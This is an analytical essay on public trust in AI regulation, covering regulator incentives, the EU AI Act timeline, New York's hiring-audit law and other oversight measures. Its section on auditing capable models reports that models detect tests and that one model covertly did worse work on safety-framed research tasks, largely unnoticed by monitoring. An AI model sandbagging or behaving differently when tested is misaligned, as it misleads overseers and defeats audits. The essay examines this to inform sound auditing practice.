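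In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that distrust can be reasonable even when the safeguards are real. They imagine a health insurer that uses AI to estimate people's risk of future illness, then uses the estimates to raise premiums or refuse coverage. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. A customer may still distrust it because the insurer earns more if the scores are too high, because she can't see how the system reaches them, or because she thinks no machine should make such a decision.

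An auditor could address some objections to an insurer's risk scores by comparing the scores with how often customers fall ill. That would not answer someone who objects to insurers using such scores at all, since a perfectly accurate score might be why she loses her insurance. Knowles and Richards could reply that their institution includes lawmakers, who can forbid insurers to use the scores. But then her complaint is political, and an auditor's certificate shouldn't be used to settle it.

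Paaßen and colleagues add that distrust has to rest on something else a person trusts, such as their own experience. People whom facial recognition repeatedly fails learn something about it that people it works well for may never notice. Regulators therefore have reason to treat distrust as information. If one group continues to distrust a certified system, the auditors may have measured the wrong thing.

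Knowles and Richards think the public has good reason to distrust AI while accountability is missing, and they value the "rhetorical power" of that distrust to draw attention to AI's failure to live up to society's values. They disagree with Paaßen and colleagues mainly about what should happen once regulation works. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI, whereas Paaßen and colleagues think some concern should remain.

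Laux proposes keeping the suspicion by building it into institutions, as he says democracies already do, so that it doesn't depend on every citizen. A jury, for example, has twelve members partly because one juror might be corrupt, and people can trust the verdict more as a result. He argues that those who oversee AI, including auditors, should likewise have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide in groups, hold limited powers, answer to courts and appeal bodies, and work in the open.

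These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for them to grow close to the companies they inspect, but it also removes people who have just learned the job, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. His proposal fits with Knowles and Richards's remark that people trust power more when the system itself restrains it, and adds some missing detail.

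### Why a regulator would do its job

These checks matter because regulators have their own interests. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *Trust AI Regulation?* using evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy whoever around them is doing better. In their model, users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, companies decide whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules properly. Regulators receive funding whenever a user adopts AI.

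Let *c* be the cost of regulating properly and *v* the further cost of punishing a company. Let *x* be the share of users who trust AI and *y* the share of companies that comply. A regulator that works properly then does better or worse than one that cuts corners by

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

which is always negative. Diligence costs money and brings in nothing, because users can't tell the two kinds of regulator apart and fund both equally. The size of the fine on companies doesn't appear in the expression at all. Parliament could double the fine and regulators would still have no reason to impose it.

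One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward, *r*, for each unsafe company they catch. The difference becomes −*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*), which can be positive while many companies break the rules. But if every company complies, *y* is 1 and the difference falls back to −*c*, because regulators have nobody left to catch and lose money by staying vigilant. Alalawi and colleagues therefore find that rewards produce only some safe development and some trust, and only if AI isn't too risky for users.

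The other remedy is for users to withhold trust from regulators with a bad record. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding, *b*, from those users. If they make up a share *x* of all users, this adds *bx* to the benefit of working properly. Unlike the reward, this incentive remains when every company complies. In that case, if *b* is 5 and the cost of working properly, *c*, is 2, the regulator gains 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2 by working properly when 80 per cent of users are willing to trust AI under a good regulator. It loses 0.5 when only 30 per cent are willing. Users who always refuse AI and users who always accept it give the regulator equally little reason to work properly, because their choice doesn't depend on what it does.

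This supports Knowles and Richards in one respect, because users in the model never have to inspect an AI system, though they do have to know whether the regulator is any good. Judging regulators is easier than inspecting AI systems, since there are far fewer of them and journalists, courts and legislators can help monitor them. But it is still a burden, and 83 per cent of people in the global survey couldn't name a single AI rule, let alone judge who was enforcing it. The model also implies that a wholly unconcerned public would soon be harmed.

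The model fits private audit firms better than government agencies with fixed budgets, because its regulators depend on the adoption of AI for their income. In the model, users can also refuse AI. Someone choosing a chatbot can, but a benefits claimant usually can't, so a claimant's distrust would have to affect the regulator through elections, courts or the press.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) develops a related model in which trusting an AI system means checking on it less often. It concludes that users will trust the right systems, and companies will have a reason to build them, only if checking is easy. Otherwise companies can shift more and more risk onto users. Published audits and plain reasons for decisions would make checking easier, which is an argument for openness even if most people never read them.

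Knowles and Richards answer the charge that their approach rewards appearances. They argue that it would be a mistake to work on making AI trustworthy without caring whether the public believes it is, because "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy." An organisation that has to convince sceptical outsiders must produce evidence, and producing it may expose faults it would otherwise have left alone.

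This is plausible when outsiders can tell good evidence from bad. When they can't, it may be easier to look trustworthy than to be trustworthy, as with the reviewer who never overrules the machine. Knowles and Richards themselves warn that companies could use documentation to "whitewash" AI. They rely on expert auditors to prevent this, so their answer depends on how good the auditors are, which the public can't easily judge either. Laux recommends testing how well human overseers perform and publishing the results. Regulators could do the same for auditors, for instance by giving them systems with known faults and reporting how many of the faults they find.

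## Whether current AI regulation meets the paper's conditions

In 2021 Knowles and Richards wrote that the work of building a regulatory system for AI "remains to be done". Governments have since built parts of one. The paper implies four conditions for such a system: organisations document their AI systems for outsiders, independent experts examine the systems, somebody has the power to penalise the organisations, and the public knows that officials use this power.

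### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to the paper's design. The European Commission writes in its overview of the law, *AI Act*, that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Knowles and Richards would object that a law can't ensure this until people see it working.

The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, for example in robot-assisted surgery. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including sorting job applications and scoring people for credit.

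The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must write technical documentation. Under the amended text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it must contain the information that regulators and "notified bodies" (independent assessors authorised by governments) need to assess whether the system complies. The intended readers are therefore experts, as Knowles and Richards wanted. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can also get the documents through a regulator.

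The Act is much weaker on independent examination. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for every purpose in Annex III except biometrics, such as facial recognition. Even a biometrics provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the assessment rules for those products, some of which require an outside assessor.

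A lender that built its own credit model would therefore be the one to approve it. No outside auditor would have to see an approval ratio of 0.70 before the lender started refusing people. Knowles and Richards include self-certification by many organisations among the things that damage trust. The Act's version is stricter than a voluntary label because the provider has to meet legal requirements and keep evidence that a regulator can demand, but the regulator has to take the initiative to inspect it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other purposes in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

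Regulators can impose substantial penalties. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. The 2026 amendments let it enter a company's premises, order access to its systems, appoint independent auditors and impose fines. It must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty, as well as decisions that end an investigation because the company has made binding commitments.

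The duty to publish comes close to making facework a legal requirement. However, it applies only to the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most lenders and employers.

### What applies in December 2026

Many of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

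| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency rules, including rules on marking AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026; some existing systems had until 2 December |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
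| Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The postponed duties include the technical documentation. Some systems may remain exempt even after the new dates, because the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A credit model launched in November 2027 could stay exempt as long as its developer makes no significant design changes, which discourages the developer from improving it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

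The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national regulators were ready. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management. National governments had until August 2025 to designate their regulators, but about a year later only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission a confirmed contact point, with three more countries awaiting a final decision. These figures come from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

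Knowles and Richards would recognise the missing standards as a failure of signification, since two honest assessors could read the same requirement differently. That is a fair argument for waiting, because fining a company for missing an unfinished standard would look arbitrary. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

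Regulators could not begin enforcing the rules that do apply until 2 August 2026. Four months is very little time for regulators to complete an investigation and impose a penalty, and even less for the public to hear about it.

### A right to reasons

*Article 86* of the Act also lets someone who faces a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused borrower, for example, would ask the bank.

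This combines the two approaches to trust. Experts examine the technical documentation, and the borrower gets reasons for the decision without having to understand the model. A bank might tell her that a model scored her application, that a loan officer followed the score, and that her frequent changes of address counted against her.

Article 86 doesn't itself entitle her to have the decision changed. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because European data protection law already contains a similar right.

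It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system and so owes the borrower no explanation. The borrower could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring. A court will probably have to settle any such dispute that arises before the new date.

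### An audit law that few employers seemed to follow

New York City has more experience with mandatory audits. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates between groups, much as in the invented lending case. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeat violations.

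Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer who posts nothing may have no such tool, may have read the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law, and a job applicant can't tell which.

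The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department.

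New York's law provides for independent examination and for documents that outsiders can read, but its enforcement relies on complaints. Applicants can complain only if they know that software assessed them, and the employers most likely to break the law are also likely to leave out the notice that would tell them. Knowles and Richards's theory predicts that norms will lose force under these conditions, so New York's experience doesn't count against it. That experience does show that a legal duty to audit achieves little unless somebody checks that the audits happen. The comptroller's review was useful because it let the public see how well the regulator was doing its job.

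### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments for the most powerful models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Public trust was one of the stated reasons for the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended.

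In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they have the standards. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies themselves set the January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they also write the standards, the auditors will mostly check whether each company keeps its own promises.

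It also matters who sees the audit results. If an auditor reports only to the company's board, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place. Knowles and Richards thought a certificate could build trust only if it was based on a genuine audit, and outsiders can't judge that from a press release. A published report, even with security details removed, would let other experts check the auditor's work.

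Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the December deadline. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but for now it provides for an auditor's approval and no punishment by an authority. The accord might still raise trust, as lenient but trusted regulators did in the financial technology experiments, but people would then be trusting safeguards that nobody can yet enforce.

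### California takes Waymo off the freeway

California used its power much more visibly on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running its cars on city streets.

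The freeway ban on Waymo's cars clearly meets the conditions on power and publicity, because the state was able to stop the conduct, did so, and made this public. Because the ban covered only freeways, the public could also tell fairly precisely what had gone wrong. The ban provides less evidence about whether regulation meets the conditions on documentation and independent examination. Waymo calculated from more than 270 million driverless miles that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and people deciding how much to trust the cars have good reason to want an independent check of that figure.

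Driverless cars are unusually easy to police because they need permission to operate and their failures happen on public roads, where people can see them. A credit model can wrongly refuse a few hundred people without any public sign of it, so regulators of less visible systems depend much more on documents and audits.

No published evidence yet shows how the ban affected public trust. It might reassure people that someone is in charge, or only make them aware that the cars did not comply with a road closure. A useful study would survey people in California and elsewhere and measure trust in the regulator separately from trust in the cars.

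### Can auditors judge the most capable models?

Knowles and Richards assume that a skilled auditor with good documentation can tell whether a system is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a credit model, which only predicts whether borrowers will repay. An auditor can run it on thousands of past applications, compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and learn most of what they need to judge it. The assumption is less reasonable for a general-purpose model, because there is no complete list of tasks to test and the model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request or the tools it has.

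An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

OpenAI described a related problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as research on making AI more capable, but about 10 per cent on matched tasks framed as safety research, where it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance, and the company did not find the exact cause. An auditor who had used only one of the framings would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

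OpenAI had far better access to the model than most outside auditors would get. Still, its staff noticed the odd behaviour and a controlled comparison exposed it, so expert examination can find such problems. Auditors need enough access and time to run such comparisons, and they can't infer from a clean result that a model will behave well everywhere. They also lack agreed standards to judge models against. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested official standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

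Documentation is also a problem, because it is supposed to record a system's intended uses. Under the EU's postponed rules, a company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, say for scoring loans, takes over the provider's duties. The original developer must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited this change. The exception is fair to developers whose customers obey, but if a lender ignores the prohibition, its auditor may have much less to examine.

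For the most capable models, auditors may find it easier to justify certifying the company's conduct: which tests it ran, what it did about bad results, and whether anyone could stop a release. That would fit Knowles and Richards's model quite well, since the institution they describe governs organisations. But the certificate would have to state its scope clearly, because the public could easily take it as a promise that the model is safe.

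### Advice that no longer fits

Knowles and Richards hoped that describing AI's "intelligence" as confined to specific contexts would calm fears of machines escaping human control. The description is still accurate for a model that only scores loan applications, but an official who applied it to a general-purpose model would contradict what many people have seen for themselves. By the paper's own reasoning, this would be bad facework because it would give people reason to doubt that the official understands the technology.

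Officials can still describe limits on how organisations use AI. A hospital could tell patients that its staff use a model to draft letters but not to choose treatments, and name the inspector who checks. Patients would then rely on the hospital to follow the rule and on the inspector to notice if it doesn't, however capable the model becomes.
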